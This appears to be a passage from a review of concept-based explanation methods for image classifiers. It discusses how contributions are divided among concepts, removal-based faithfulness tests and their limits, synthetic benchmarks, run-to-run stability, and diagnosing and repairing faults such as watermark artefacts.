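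In the same paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared five explainers that copied different numbers of stages from the target network. All five had very similar results for accuracy and for ranking the attributes, but their maps of where they found each attribute differed greatly. Even with a prior, then, explainers with similar scores can give different explanations of the same network.

*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of sum to explain fraud detection systems for an online shop. Its explainer predicts which warning signs a transaction contains and multiplies each prediction by a weight for that transaction. The weights are positive and add up to 1, which limits the options, but different weights can still produce the same score. If the predictions for three warning signs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the fraud score is 0.5, the explainer could give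 all the weight to the second sign or split it equally between the other two.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Bento and colleagues also tried learning the concepts and the weights together. This reproduced the scores more accurately. For a neural network, the match was 97.1%, compared with 94.7% when they trained the concept detectors first and then kept them fixed. But the joint version was worse at recognising the concepts. They call this problem task contamination, meaning that training the explainer to match the score changes what a concept means. Keeping the detectors fixed, as in the bird report, prevents this.

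Fixed detectors still have to be accurate. Bento and colleagues had few expert labels, so they trained other models to label the remaining transactions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies a related use of machine-made concept labels and proves that wrong labels need not harm a concept model, as long as the errors are not systematically related to the features the underlying network has learned. Random mistakes in labelling grey hair would then do little harm to a detector, but labelling every pale background as grey hair would make it less accurate.

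Another way to avoid an ambiguous division is to do without a separate explainer, as *FaCT* (2025) does. Its class score is a sum of concept activations, each multiplied by a weight that the predicting network itself computes for the image, so the contributions add up to the actual score rather than an approximation of it. This requires a network designed for the purpose, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted to explain networks without changing how they make predictions.

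## Testing whether the reported numbers are right

Chen and colleagues could compare the explainer's total directly with the target network's score. To check how the explainer divided that total among the visual concepts, they first had to construct "true" contributions by removing filters. Other methods face the same problem, because it is much easier to verify a total than to verify how it is divided.

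### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how a model behaves for a particular input, and plausible if people find it reasonable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) adopt this definition of faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

A report can look sensible and still be wrong about the network, or the reverse. Suppose a network learned from photographs in which most of the birds were flying, and 8 of its 10 points for "bird" come from the sky and 2 from the head. A report that credits the sky with 80% would be right, even though it would look odd to anyone who knows birds. They would find it more sensible to credit the head with 60% and the wing with 40%, but those numbers would be wrong about the network.

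When an explanation highlights the expected region, readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the network relies on that region. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) discusses training that makes heatmaps overlap more closely with tumours in medical scans. Closer overlap is evidence of where the heatmap points, but it doesn't establish that the network relies more on the tumour.

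### Why there is no answer key

Photographs come with class labels, and some collections also outline heads and wings, but nobody can label how many points the wing added to a network's score. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in the network, but they won't find a list of concept contributions there, because the contributions depend on the chosen concepts, the reference point and the definition of a contribution.

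*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a second branch to a classifier and trains it to imitate CLIP, so that a user can name almost any concept. To measure a concept's contribution, it masks the filters most important to that concept one by one and records how far the class probability falls. Kuroki and Yamasaki could check the concepts' locations against labelled outlines, but they acknowledge that they had no true contributions to compare with, so they evaluated the contributions by inspecting examples.

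In a picture of a tench, a kind of fish, the concept "fish" had a large effect. This is reassuring mainly because it is what a person would expect. Another example is more informative because it tests a consequence of the explanation, though only for one picture. ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and the method gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When the researchers masked the yellow regions, the network classified the picture correctly. Kuroki and Yamasaki describe validating contributions quantitatively as an open problem.

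### Asking people which explanation is better

Zhou and colleagues tested their method for splitting a linear score against three others: two kinds of heatmap, and an explanation based on single filters named by *Network Dissection*. Crowdworkers saw two explanations of the same network's prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and judged on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. For each combination of network and pair of methods, the researchers collected 200 evaluations from at least 40 workers. On average, the workers preferred the new method for all four networks.

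This study measures how plausible the explanations seem to workers. One worker preferred an explanation of "locker room" because the other robot had used features that "are not attributes of a locker room". If the network had relied on those features, the worker would have preferred the less faithful explanation. Zhou and colleagues still present the study as evidence that their explanations are more faithful as well as easier to interpret.

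In a second experiment, the workers saw ResNet50 and another network explained by the same method and judged which network was more reasonable. With the new method, they rated ResNet50 above AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. This agrees with an independent measure, since ResNet50 is more accurate than those three. They mostly rated it equal to a mirror-image copy of itself. The result suggests that the explanations help people choose between networks, but it doesn't confirm any individual percentage.

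### Removing concepts in order

Researchers can also test a report's implications on the network. If the head contributed more than the branch, removing the head should lower the score more. Fel, Boutin and colleagues adapted three tests of this kind from work on heatmaps. They describe an image by its amount of each concept, rebuild the activations from those amounts, and feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network. To remove a concept, they set its amount to zero.

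- **Concept deletion** removes the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important according to the report, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better.
- **Concept insertion** starts with every amount at zero and restores the concepts, again starting with the most important. A large area is better.
- **μFidelity** removes random groups of concepts, all of the same size. It calculates the correlation between the total importance of each group and the resulting drop in the score. The best possible value is 1.

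Suppose the rebuilt activations give "bird" a score of 10, of which the head contributes 5, the wing 3 and a branch 2. The table shows the score after each step for three rankings, and the area is the average height of the curve.

| Ranking | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, branch | 10, 5, 2, 0 | 4.0 | 0, 5, 8, 10 | 6.0 |
| Wing, head, branch | 10, 7, 2, 0 | 4.7 | 0, 3, 8, 10 | 5.3 |
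| Branch, wing, head | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 6.0 | 0, 2, 5, 10 | 4.0 |

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the concepts. A report that gave the head 8 points, the wing 1.5 and the branch 0.5 would get the same areas under the curves as the correct one. μFidelity takes the amounts into account, but wrong amounts can still score very high. Removing one concept at a time lowers the class score by 5, 3 and 2 points, and these drops have a correlation of 0.98 with the reported 8, 1.5 and 0.5.

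An area is hard to interpret without a comparison, so many researchers also remove concepts in random order. In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* (2020), Wu, Su and colleagues ran a version of this test in which they added image segments to a blank picture or removed them from the original. Adding the five most important concepts recovered over 74% of the original accuracy in all three CNNs, and the accuracy changed faster than with a random order or a TCAV ranking.

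Hossain and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their graph of concepts. For pictures of ambulances and recreational vehicles, the deletion area was 0.706 with their ranking and 0.855 with a random one, and the insertion area was 0.941 with their ranking and 0.863 with a random one. Their ranking also did better than a random one on three collections of skin images, though the results varied widely from image to image.

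The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), removing the ten most influential concepts changed 16.9% of CLIP's predictions, while removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%. The ranking is clearly better than chance, but more than four-fifths of the predictions did not change when the top ten concepts were removed, so much of the evidence for those predictions must come from outside those ten.

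A fair comparison also has to use the same concepts for every method. *FaCT* points out that methods with different concept sets may differ in how many concepts they have and how evenly the evidence is spread among them. Removing one concept can then delete a large part of the evidence in one method and a small part in another, even if both rankings are perfect.

### Why four methods get perfect results

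Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four ways of calculating importance are optimal on all three tests when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, whose activations the last layer turns into class scores. The first three are gradient times input (called gradient times presence above), integrated gradients and occlusion (another name for removal). The fourth, RISE, multiplies the amounts of all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1. A concept's importance is the average score when its own amount is left unchanged.

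The proof relies on the score being a simple sum:

score = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here b is a constant, and each c is the amount of a concept multiplied by the effect of one unit of it on the score. Removing a concept lowers the score by exactly its c, regardless of which other concepts have already been removed. Removing concepts in order from largest c to smallest therefore gives the lowest deletion curve, and adding them back in the same order gives the highest insertion curve, so any method that ranks the concepts by c is optimal on both tests.

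For μFidelity, the drop caused by removing a group is the sum of its c values. A method gets a correlation of 1 if its importance values have the form

importance = k × c + constant

where k is positive and the constant is the same for every concept. All four methods meet this condition. The plain gradient doesn't, because it ignores how much of a concept the image contains.

A method can be optimal on these tests and still report the wrong percentages. In the bird example, the first three methods give 5, 3 and 2, or 50%, 30% and 20%. RISE gives 7.5, 6.5 and 6, which would be 37.5%, 32.5% and 30% in a pie chart. Both sets of numbers get perfect results on all three tests. The paper's appendix also derives values for integrated gradients that are half the correct size, apparently because of a calculus error. The theorems still hold because none of the tests depends on the scale.

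Infidelity, a measure Shanklin and colleagues describe, is better suited to checking amounts. It is the average squared difference between the score change an explanation predicts and the actual change. When the measure is adapted to removing one concept at a time, the contributions 5, 3 and 2 have an infidelity of 0. The RISE values have errors of 2.5, 3.5 and 4, so their infidelity is 11.5, the average of the squared errors.

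The theorems also concern the activations rebuilt from the concepts, which can differ considerably from the original ones. Suppose the network's score is 14 for the actual picture but 10 for the rebuilt activations. Deletion starts at 10, so even a perfect curve gives no information about the other 4 points.

Visser and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the deletion test that changes the original activations. It measures how far the activations extend along a concept vector and subtracts that part. This avoids the loss from rebuilding, but deleting one concept can also remove part of another. In the earlier bedroom example, the vector for "bed" was (1, 0, 0), the vector for "pillow" was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activations were (2, 1, 4). Subtracting "bed" leaves (0, 1, 4), and the measured presence of "pillow" falls from 2 to 0.8.

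A more basic limitation is that the tests and the winning methods treat absence the same way. Occlusion calculates how far the score falls when a concept's amount is set to zero, and the deletion test then sets the amounts to zero and records the fall. Their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that zero is the right reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes a similar circularity in tests of whether contributions add up to a difference in score, because methods designed to make them add up pass automatically.

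In earlier layers, the effect of removing a concept can depend on which other concepts are present, so the theorems no longer apply. Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested eight methods at different depths of ResNet50, and the results on all three tests generally improved towards the end of the network.

### Objections to removal

Kumar and Ahuja reject all deletion tests for concept explanations, partly because nobody has established how to delete one concept without affecting others. ACE paints the concept's segments grey, CRAFT sets the concept's amount to zero, and Vielhaben and colleagues fill the region with invented image content. These choices can lead to different results for the same ranking. Deletion tests are still in use, and *CBM-Bench* used a fixed value of zero in November 2026.

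Their other objection is that removal can create activations the network never encountered in training. If a method deletes "head" but leaves "beak", the remaining layers receive a combination that no photograph would produce. A fall in the score may then reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the loss of the head. The problem also makes deliberate deception possible. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on an undesirable feature by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

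*CBM-Bench* compares six concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then use them to predict the class. Its deletion and insertion tests conflict on a collection of images with labelled parts. The three models with the best deletion results had the three worst insertion results, and the model with the worst deletion result had the best insertion result. One possible explanation is that some models' accuracy collapses as soon as anything is missing. Such a model would have a small deletion area whatever the order of removal, and its accuracy would recover only near the end of the insertion test.

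Pixel-level tests can conflict too. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two kinds of heatmap on a network that recognises plant diseases from leaves. Removing the highlighted pixels first gave deletion areas of 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for random removal, but the insertion test favoured the heatmaps. The paper's explanation is that the evidence was spread across the leaf, so plenty remained after the highlighted region was removed. Random removal may also have damaged the texture of the whole leaf.

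Some conflicts arise because the tests measure different things. If the head and the wing are interchangeable, as in the "a or b" score, the head does well on insertion because it produces a full score by itself, but badly on deletion because the wing keeps the score full without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, a measure of whether the selected features are enough, and a measure of whether the model depends on them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that anyone who uses a test has to justify its choices for their purpose.

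Correlated concepts cause a related problem because a network can infer one from another. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes this problem in language models, which may still infer a person's race from their name after researchers delete the race from a question. An image network might likewise infer a missing beak from the head around it. The deletion test would then understate how much the network normally relies on the beak.

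### Better ways to remove something

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several proposed remedies for unfamiliar inputs. ROAR removes the supposedly important content from the images and retrains the network on the result, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. However, the shape of a gap can give away the class, as a bird-shaped hole would. To address this, ROAR's successor, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated content and doesn't retrain the network. The paper's own method regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of items at random.

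Retraining means that the test no longer examines the original network. It can also make the problem of correlated concepts worse. If the original network relied on beaks, a network retrained on pictures without beaks could learn to use heads and be just as accurate, so beaks would seem to have hardly mattered.

Replacing a concept is often safer than deleting it. *Walk the Talk?* argues that a language model is more likely to use a new value than to infer the old one from context. *Why Fake?* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that detect faked images. It combines the concept amounts from one image with the rest of the activations from another, then checks whether the prediction matches that of the image that supplied the concepts. The combination may still be unusual, even though the amounts come from a real image. Exchanging all the concepts together shows only that they matter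 as a group, so measuring each concept's contribution requires changing it separately.

*OCCAM* (2026) tests a method by removing from the image the region where the method locates each concept, then measuring the drop in the class score. It applies this test to *CE-FAM*, whose inventors had no quantitative test of this kind. *OCCAM* found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for *CE-FAM*. The comparison excludes regions that cover at least 99% of the image, but a region that covers half of it could still cause a large drop simply because of its size. Removing a random region of the same size would be a useful control.

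None of these remedies recovers each concept's true contribution. Removal tests are most convincing when they compare two rankings of the same concepts in the same network, include a random order, and give similar results for more than one kind of removal.

### Building the answer in

Another approach is to create a task in which the researcher knows what the network should use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* series. The network has to identify the shape, and the background doesn't help, so a good heatmap should highlight the shape. In a real photograph of a bird, the bird's outline wouldn't serve as the right answer, because the network might also use the background.

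*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses artificial images to test whether a method detects the right concepts and selects the right rule connecting them. The images contain up to 16 abstract patterns, each standing for a concept. Each of the three classes has two rules, and every rule mentions 8 of the 16 concepts. The test therefore doesn't rely on uncertain labels for natural images.

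*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes other designs. One joins patches from several classes into a mosaic, so an explanation of one class should highlight that class's patches. Another calculates the output from measurable properties of the image, such as the area of a region. A third changes individual parts of an image and uses the resulting changes in the prediction as the right answer, so it is a form of removal test.

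Researchers can build an artificial dataset around a known rule, but a network trained on it may learn a different one. If two of the rule's eight concepts were enough to separate the classes, the network could ignore the other six. An explanation that listed only those two would then be faithful, yet the benchmark would mark it as incomplete. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that a benchmark's reference answers are trustworthy only when researchers pair the data with handcrafted models, whose calculations they set themselves.

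The earlier experiments with captions and coloured letters avoided part of this problem by measuring each trained network's overall reliance on the added text. This is less specific than measuring the text's contribution for each picture.

Even in a network built by hand, the correct contributions can depend on the definition. If the network computes exactly max(0, a + b − 1), the contributions of a and b could be 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 0.5. The clearest cases are plain sums, for which the standard definitions agree once the reference point is fixed, and concepts that cannot affect the score. Any report that gives a substantial contribution to a concept that cannot affect the score is wrong under all four definitions.

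Several recent benchmarks test concept bottleneck models. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate labelled datasets, varying the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels so they can trace a failure to the model's design or its data. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* uses artificial images with known concepts to check whether a model detects each concept and whether its concept vectors point in the right directions. It also shows that models built on random concept vectors can classify accurately, so high accuracy isn't evidence that the named concepts are correct.

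### Repeating the whole procedure

Without knowing the true answer, a researcher can run the procedure again on the same network and picture and see whether the report changes. The step to repeat is the extraction for discovered concepts, the training for an explainer, and the choice of examples for concept vectors based on examples. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) does a version of this when it calculates a concept's importance once with real example images and once with generated ones, and treats a large difference as a warning.

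Concept extraction can be unstable even when the data stay the same. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained a common sparse autoencoder repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. The concept vectors from different runs had a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical vectors. A researcher therefore has to match the concepts from two such runs before comparing their percentages, and can't make that comparison for a concept with no close counterpart.

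*ConceptSMILE* (2026) repeatedly explained the same medical images without changing anything. The importance scores generally varied little in the version of the method that uses a medical segmentation model. In the version that uses a generative model of images and language, the variation depended on the concept and the dataset. For example, scores for the optic disc were particularly variable in one collection of eye images. A range for each concept is therefore more useful than a single stability figure for the whole method, which would hide these differences.

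The bird report gives a single figure for the torso, 47.4%, without a range. If five explainers trained with different random seeds gave the torso 39%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 55%, the average would also be 47.4%, and the torso would still be well ahead of the head (17.8%). But if the smaller figures varied by even a few points, it would be uncertain whether the head contributed more than the neck area (15.1%).

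Stable numbers can still be wrong. An explainer that assigned one-sixth of every score to each of the six bird parts would give identical results in every run. A strong prior has a similar effect because it pulls each new explainer towards the same division of the score.

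## Using the report to find faulty representations

Chen and colleagues want people to use concept reports to diagnose networks. They claim that abnormal explanations, meaning ones that conflict with common sense, "usually reflect problematic feature representations", but they don't test this. They don't count how many abnormal explanations reflected a real fault, and they don't confirm or repair a fault in either experiment.

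The claim depends on several premises. Suppose a report on a photograph of a street market attributes 10% of the "market" score to a sofa. A reader who concludes that the network is faulty assumes that:

- the report is faithful, so some part of the network really did add 10% of the score
- the name is right, so that part of the network detects sofas and not, say, heaps of cloth
- sofas should not matter for recognising a market.

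If all of this is true, the network uses evidence that it shouldn't. Its representation of sofas may still be sound, because the network could detect sofas perfectly but give them the wrong weight in the last layer. The difference matters for a repair, since changing those weights can't improve a poor detector.

### A disturbing answer from a weak explanation

The most striking example in Chen and colleagues' paper comes from the face experiment. For all three portraits they show, the main reasons for the "attractive" prediction included "not blurry" and "not chubby". "Young", "no gray hair" and "no double chins" each appeared for two portraits, and "no big nose" and "not wearing hat" appeared together for one.

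The report supports only the conclusion that features that lower the "chubby" score tend to raise the "attractive" score. Many people would object to a network that judges looks by weight and age, but the report doesn't establish that this one does, because the explainer misses about two-fifths of the variation in the "attractive" score and the "chubby" output doesn't feed into that score.

Even if that is right, the network may have learned its task correctly. It was trained on labelled portraits, and the people who labelled them may have called young, slim faces attractive more often. Anyone can check this without the network by comparing how often portraits with and without gray hair are labelled "attractive". A large gap would mean the problem lies in the labels, or in the decision to train a network to rate looks at all.

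"Not blurry" is a better candidate for a fault, because sharpness is a property of the photograph, not the face. It is also easy to test, since blurring a portrait slightly should lower its score if the report is right.

### Names that may not fit

Zhou and colleagues found two odd explanations when they split the scores of scene classifiers into contributions from visual concepts. VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk and a market, but "airplane" contributed to the crosswalk score and "sofa" to the market score. ResNet18 gave the same answers using more relevant concepts. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that VGG16 may sometimes reach correct answers using the wrong concepts.

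The concept vectors could also be faulty. Photographs of airplanes often show tarmac with painted lines, so an airplane vector trained on them might respond partly to the lines. White lines on a road are good evidence for "crosswalk", so the report would then look just as strange even if the network were working correctly.

Zhou and colleagues' measurements make this a serious possibility. When they tested how well their vectors detected concepts in new images, the mean average precision was 0.691 for VGG16 and 0.784 for ResNet18, where 1 is perfect. Some of the difference between the two networks' explanations may therefore come from VGG16's less accurate vectors. To check the "airplane" vector, a researcher could measure the presence of "airplane" in pictures of empty runways and in pictures of airplanes in the sky. If the runways scored higher, the vector's name would be wrong.

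Medical researchers have a more systematic way to check names. In *Concept attribution* (2020), Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues studied a ResNet101 that distinguishes tumours from other breast tissue. They chose measurements that pathologists care about, such as the area of cell nuclei, and trained a linear model to predict each measurement from the network's activations. They calculated R², the share of the measurement's variation that the linear model predicts in new images. A perfect model has an R² of 1. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, a concept with random values had an R² of zero or less.

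In a late layer, R² was 0.60 for the area of the nuclei and between 0.63 and 0.70 for three measures of their texture. R² was low and unstable for two other measures of shape, so Graziani and colleagues left them out of the explanation. A similar check on VGG16 might have given reason to remove "airplane" or to trust it more. The check can't prove that a network represents a concept, because a model can predict the area of a nucleus from something else that varies with area, such as how dark the tissue is.

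### Concepts that are not in the picture

Some strange entries in a report correctly describe a network's mistake. Zhou and colleagues show a picture of a recreation room with playing cards spread over a table. ResNet18 classified it as an art school, and its report listed "hand", "paper" and "drawing". VGG16 classified it as a cafeteria, and its report listed "table", "chair" and "map".

The picture contains no drawings or maps, so the detectors presumably responded to the cards. "Drawing" is sensible evidence for "art school", so a reader who checked only whether each concept suits the class would find nothing wrong with ResNet18's explanation. Comparing the listed concepts with the picture reveals the error, which points to a problem with detection rather than with the weights.

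A ResNet50 classified an astronaut as a shovel, and this mistake seems to combine both problems. The main concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", and Fel, Picard and colleagues suggest that the training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers. If so, the network matched them to the most similar concept it had learned, which is a detection error. It also treated ski pants as evidence for a shovel, which is a questionable use of context, though understandable if many training photographs showed people clearing snow.

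These two problems lead to different predictions. If the network relies on context, it should give high "shovel" scores to skiers who have no shovel. If the main problem is the unfamiliar spacesuit, the network should mostly classify photographs of skiers correctly but still misclassify astronauts in other settings. People chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" by looking at image crops, so an experiment would also help to show whether "ski pants" means ski pants or any baggy pale cloth.

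### What should matter for a class

Common sense is an unreliable guide to what a network should use. Fel, Boutin and colleagues analysed ResNet50's class "lemon" by finding the most important concept in each picture. They then calculated each concept's prevalence (how often it is the most important) and reliability (the network's accuracy on those pictures).

The texture of lemon peel came first in 90% of the pictures. Another concept, "pile of round, yellow objects", had a reliability of only 40%, meaning the network was wrong in most of the pictures where that concept came first. A reader would have no cause to question it in a report, because such a pile is a reasonable sign of lemons.

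The low figure doesn't prove that the concept caused the errors. Pictures of piles may be harder, because each lemon is small and other fruit may lie nearby. There were also few pictures in which the pile concept came first, since peel texture came first in 90% of all the pictures and the other three concepts shared the remaining 10%. A better test would be to set the amount of the pile concept to zero in these pictures. If the accuracy rose, the concept was misleading the network, but if it fell, the concept was helping with difficult pictures.

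The network misclassified an orange as a lemon because the two fruits have similar peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because the roof was shaped like a lemon wedge. Peel texture and wedge shape are both sensible evidence for "lemon", but neither is enough to rule out the alternatives.

Medicine also has borderline cases. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, distinguish artefacts unrelated to the disease, such as a scanner's watermark, from those that have a medical meaning but don't affect the diagnosis, such as a mark that a dermatologist has drawn on the skin. If doctors usually mark suspicious lesions, the mark carries information about cancer. A network that relies on it could be accurate in that clinic but useless for a patient whom no doctor has examined yet. Whether the mark should matter therefore depends on how people will use the network.

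One safeguard is to decide what should affect the prediction before seeing any explanation. Graziani and colleagues recommend starting with specific questions and expectations, for example that changes in colour should not influence the diagnosis of breast tissue. Readers are then less likely to invent a justification for a surprising result or to distrust every unfamiliar concept.

### Changing the concept and running the network again

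A suspicious entry becomes much stronger evidence if someone changes the concept and the prediction changes as expected. Achtibat and colleagues describe a case that still needs this test. VGG-16 correctly recognised swimming trunks in a picture of a man standing in water, but none of the five most relevant filters seemed to respond to the trunks. Three responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and the other two responded to water.

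Achtibat and colleagues see this as a sign of "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. They may be right, but other filters in the layer could have detected the trunks, each with a smaller contribution. Replacing the trunks with jeans would test this. If the network still predicted "swimming trunks" with similar confidence, it would be relying on the man and the water.

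Kuroki and Yamasaki took this extra step with the indigo bunting that ResNet50 had mistaken for a goldfinch. The negative contribution of "yellow" means that the score for the correct class rose when they masked the filters most important to that concept. When they then covered the yellow regions of the picture, patch by patch, ResNet50 classified the bird correctly.

The second change is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the same filters as the first. It shows that something in those patches caused the mistake, but it doesn't prove that yellow was responsible, because covering the patches also removed their shapes and textures. Recolouring the patches would test this more directly, and covering random patches of the same size would show how easily any damage to the picture changes the answer.

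Even if yellow was the cause, the network's use of it may be reasonable, because goldfinches are yellow. Removing "yellow" from the network would correct this prediction but probably cause errors on real goldfinches. If there is a fault, it is that the network gave the colour too much weight in a picture that also showed a blue bird.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues investigated a more clearly irrelevant concept in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The researchers ranked the filters by their relevance within that band. The top filters seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the pictures that activated them most strongly. The pictures in which these filters were most relevant to a prediction narrowed this down to the white strokes of written characters.

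They then switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another and recorded the network's confidence in its four top classes. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe, but they were not decisive. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also relies on other features and works correctly for safes without watermarks.

For this photograph, the first part of that conclusion is well supported. The test was harsh because switching off a filter also removes any legitimate evidence it carries. However, filters outside the top 20 may still have responded to the watermark. The second part is more doubtful because it generalises from one picture. Suppose the watermark adds 3 points to the "safe" score. If "safe" has 12 points and the next class has 7, the network will still choose "safe" without the watermark. If "safe" has only 9 points in a darker photograph and the other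 class still has 7, removing the watermark would reduce "safe" to 6 and the network would choose the other class.

The suspicious explanation led to a fault in the training data that was not limited to safes. The researchers looked for other classes in which filter 361, one of the watermark filters, was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The thin white lettering is sometimes hard to see, which may be why nobody had removed these pictures from the dataset.

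The same search also showed that the filter helped to detect whiskers for "puma" and the web itself for "spider web", so deleting it could damage predictions that use it legitimately. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that correcting it only for specific classes might be better. In a network whose score is a weighted sum of filters, a researcher could set the filter's weight to zero for "safe" and leave it unchanged for "puma". VGG-16 has more layers after its filters, so the correction would have to be more complicated.

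### Can people recognise a planted fault?

In these examples, experts interpreted explanations produced by their own methods. Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether other people could use explanations to detect a fault. They trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of predictions for pictures with the border and decided whether the border had affected each prediction.

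The researchers recruited participants through an online platform and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Their own method combined a heatmap for each relevant filter with example pictures of what the filter detects. The table compares it with two of the others. Correct detection is the share of "yes" answers when the border affected the prediction, and correct rejection is the share of "no" answers when it did not.

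| Explanation | Correct detection | Correct rejection | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% in every column, so the integrated gradients heatmaps were almost useless for this task. Yet the people who used them were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%. Those who used concept relevance were about 76% confident and found their explanations the least clear. People can therefore find an explanation clear and feel confident using it even when it is a poor tool for finding faults.

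The study supports using concepts for diagnosis, but it also shows a weakness in Chen and colleagues' claim. Even with the best method, participants wrongly blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. With this false-alarm rate, whether most alarms reflect real faults depends on how common faults are.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 predictions depend on an artefact. At the rates in the study, people would flag 89 of them. They would also wrongly flag about 247 of the other 900, so only 27% of the flagged predictions would depend on the artefact. If half of all predictions depended on it, that share would be about 76%.

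Finding an unknown fault is probably harder than the task in the study. The participants knew which artefact to look for, whereas someone inspecting a new network first has to notice that a concept is suspicious. But the participants were not specialists, and a radiologist might do better with medical images.

### When the report looks sensible

An explanation that agrees with common sense can also come from a faulty network. For a picture of a living room, Zhou and colleagues attribute 24.8% of the score to wall, 9.3% to sofa, 6.25% to table, smaller shares to other concepts, and 40.2% to a residual. Few people would object to the named concepts, but the residual is larger than any of them, and a reader can't tell what it contains.

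Suppose many of the living-room photographs in the training data came from one estate agent and had its logo in the corner. If the list of concepts didn't include the logo, the report would still show a wall, a sofa and a table, and the logo's contribution would end up in the residual or in a concept whose vector pointed in a similar direction.

Medical images contain many cues that are difficult to list. Pahde and colleagues mention slight differences in colour or brightness between scanners, which have no particular location in the image. They also cite networks that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but could identify the hospital system each scan came from. The hospital system helped predict pneumonia because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others. A report that listed only medical findings could not have shown the hospital system's contribution separately.

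Searching for concepts without labels may miss an artefact. The search groups activations by statistical patterns, and Pahde and colleagues point out that none of the resulting directions has to match the artefact. An artefact may also share a direction with valid evidence. In skin images, for instance, the colours that indicate a dangerous lesion may be entangled with natural differences in skin tone.

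Using a model such as CLIP to supply the concepts creates a similar problem. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that CLIP tends to respond to the most prominent things in a picture and has difficulty with finer details, so it could easily miss a faint watermark. A longer list of concepts might include the watermark, but Kuroki and Yamasaki warn that a very long list adds noise from irrelevant concepts.

The choice of pictures can also hide faults. Fel, Picard and colleagues extract concepts from all the pictures that a network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong. Using only correctly classified pictures could hide biases and failures. A concept that makes the network detect shovels on the moon is more likely to be found in pictures wrongly classified as shovels than in pictures of real shovels.

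Ranking filters within a region, as in the watermark analysis, is useful here because it doesn't require a list of concept names. A researcher can select any part of a picture that looks irrelevant to the prediction and see which filters contributed there. This works for a logo or a ruler, but not for a change in brightness that affects the whole image.

### From a diagnosis to a repair

Pahde and colleagues describe a complete procedure for correcting a network, called Reveal2Revise. It finds a suspected artefact, builds a representation of it inside the network, changes the network so that it relies less on the artefact, and tests the result. Their main addition is a way to find affected images without labelling the whole dataset by hand:

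1. Start with a few images that contain the artefact, such as a plaster on the skin, and train a concept vector for it.
2. Give every image a score by multiplying its activations by this vector.
3. Have people inspect the images with the highest scores and correct any wrong labels.
4. Train the vector again on the corrected labels, and repeat.

A heatmap for the finished vector then shows where the artefact is in each image. Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that ranks images by the artefact's relevance to a particular class rather than by its activation. This could help with cases like the watermark filter, because it separates classes where a concept is an artefact from classes where it is valid evidence.

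The repair needs an accurate vector, but a trained classifier's direction can differ from the one in which the network stores the concept. Subtracting the wrong direction from the activations would leave some of the artefact and remove some valid evidence. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the vector in a way that is less sensitive to this problem. They report that the whole procedure made VGG16, ResNet50 and a transformer more robust on medical tasks.

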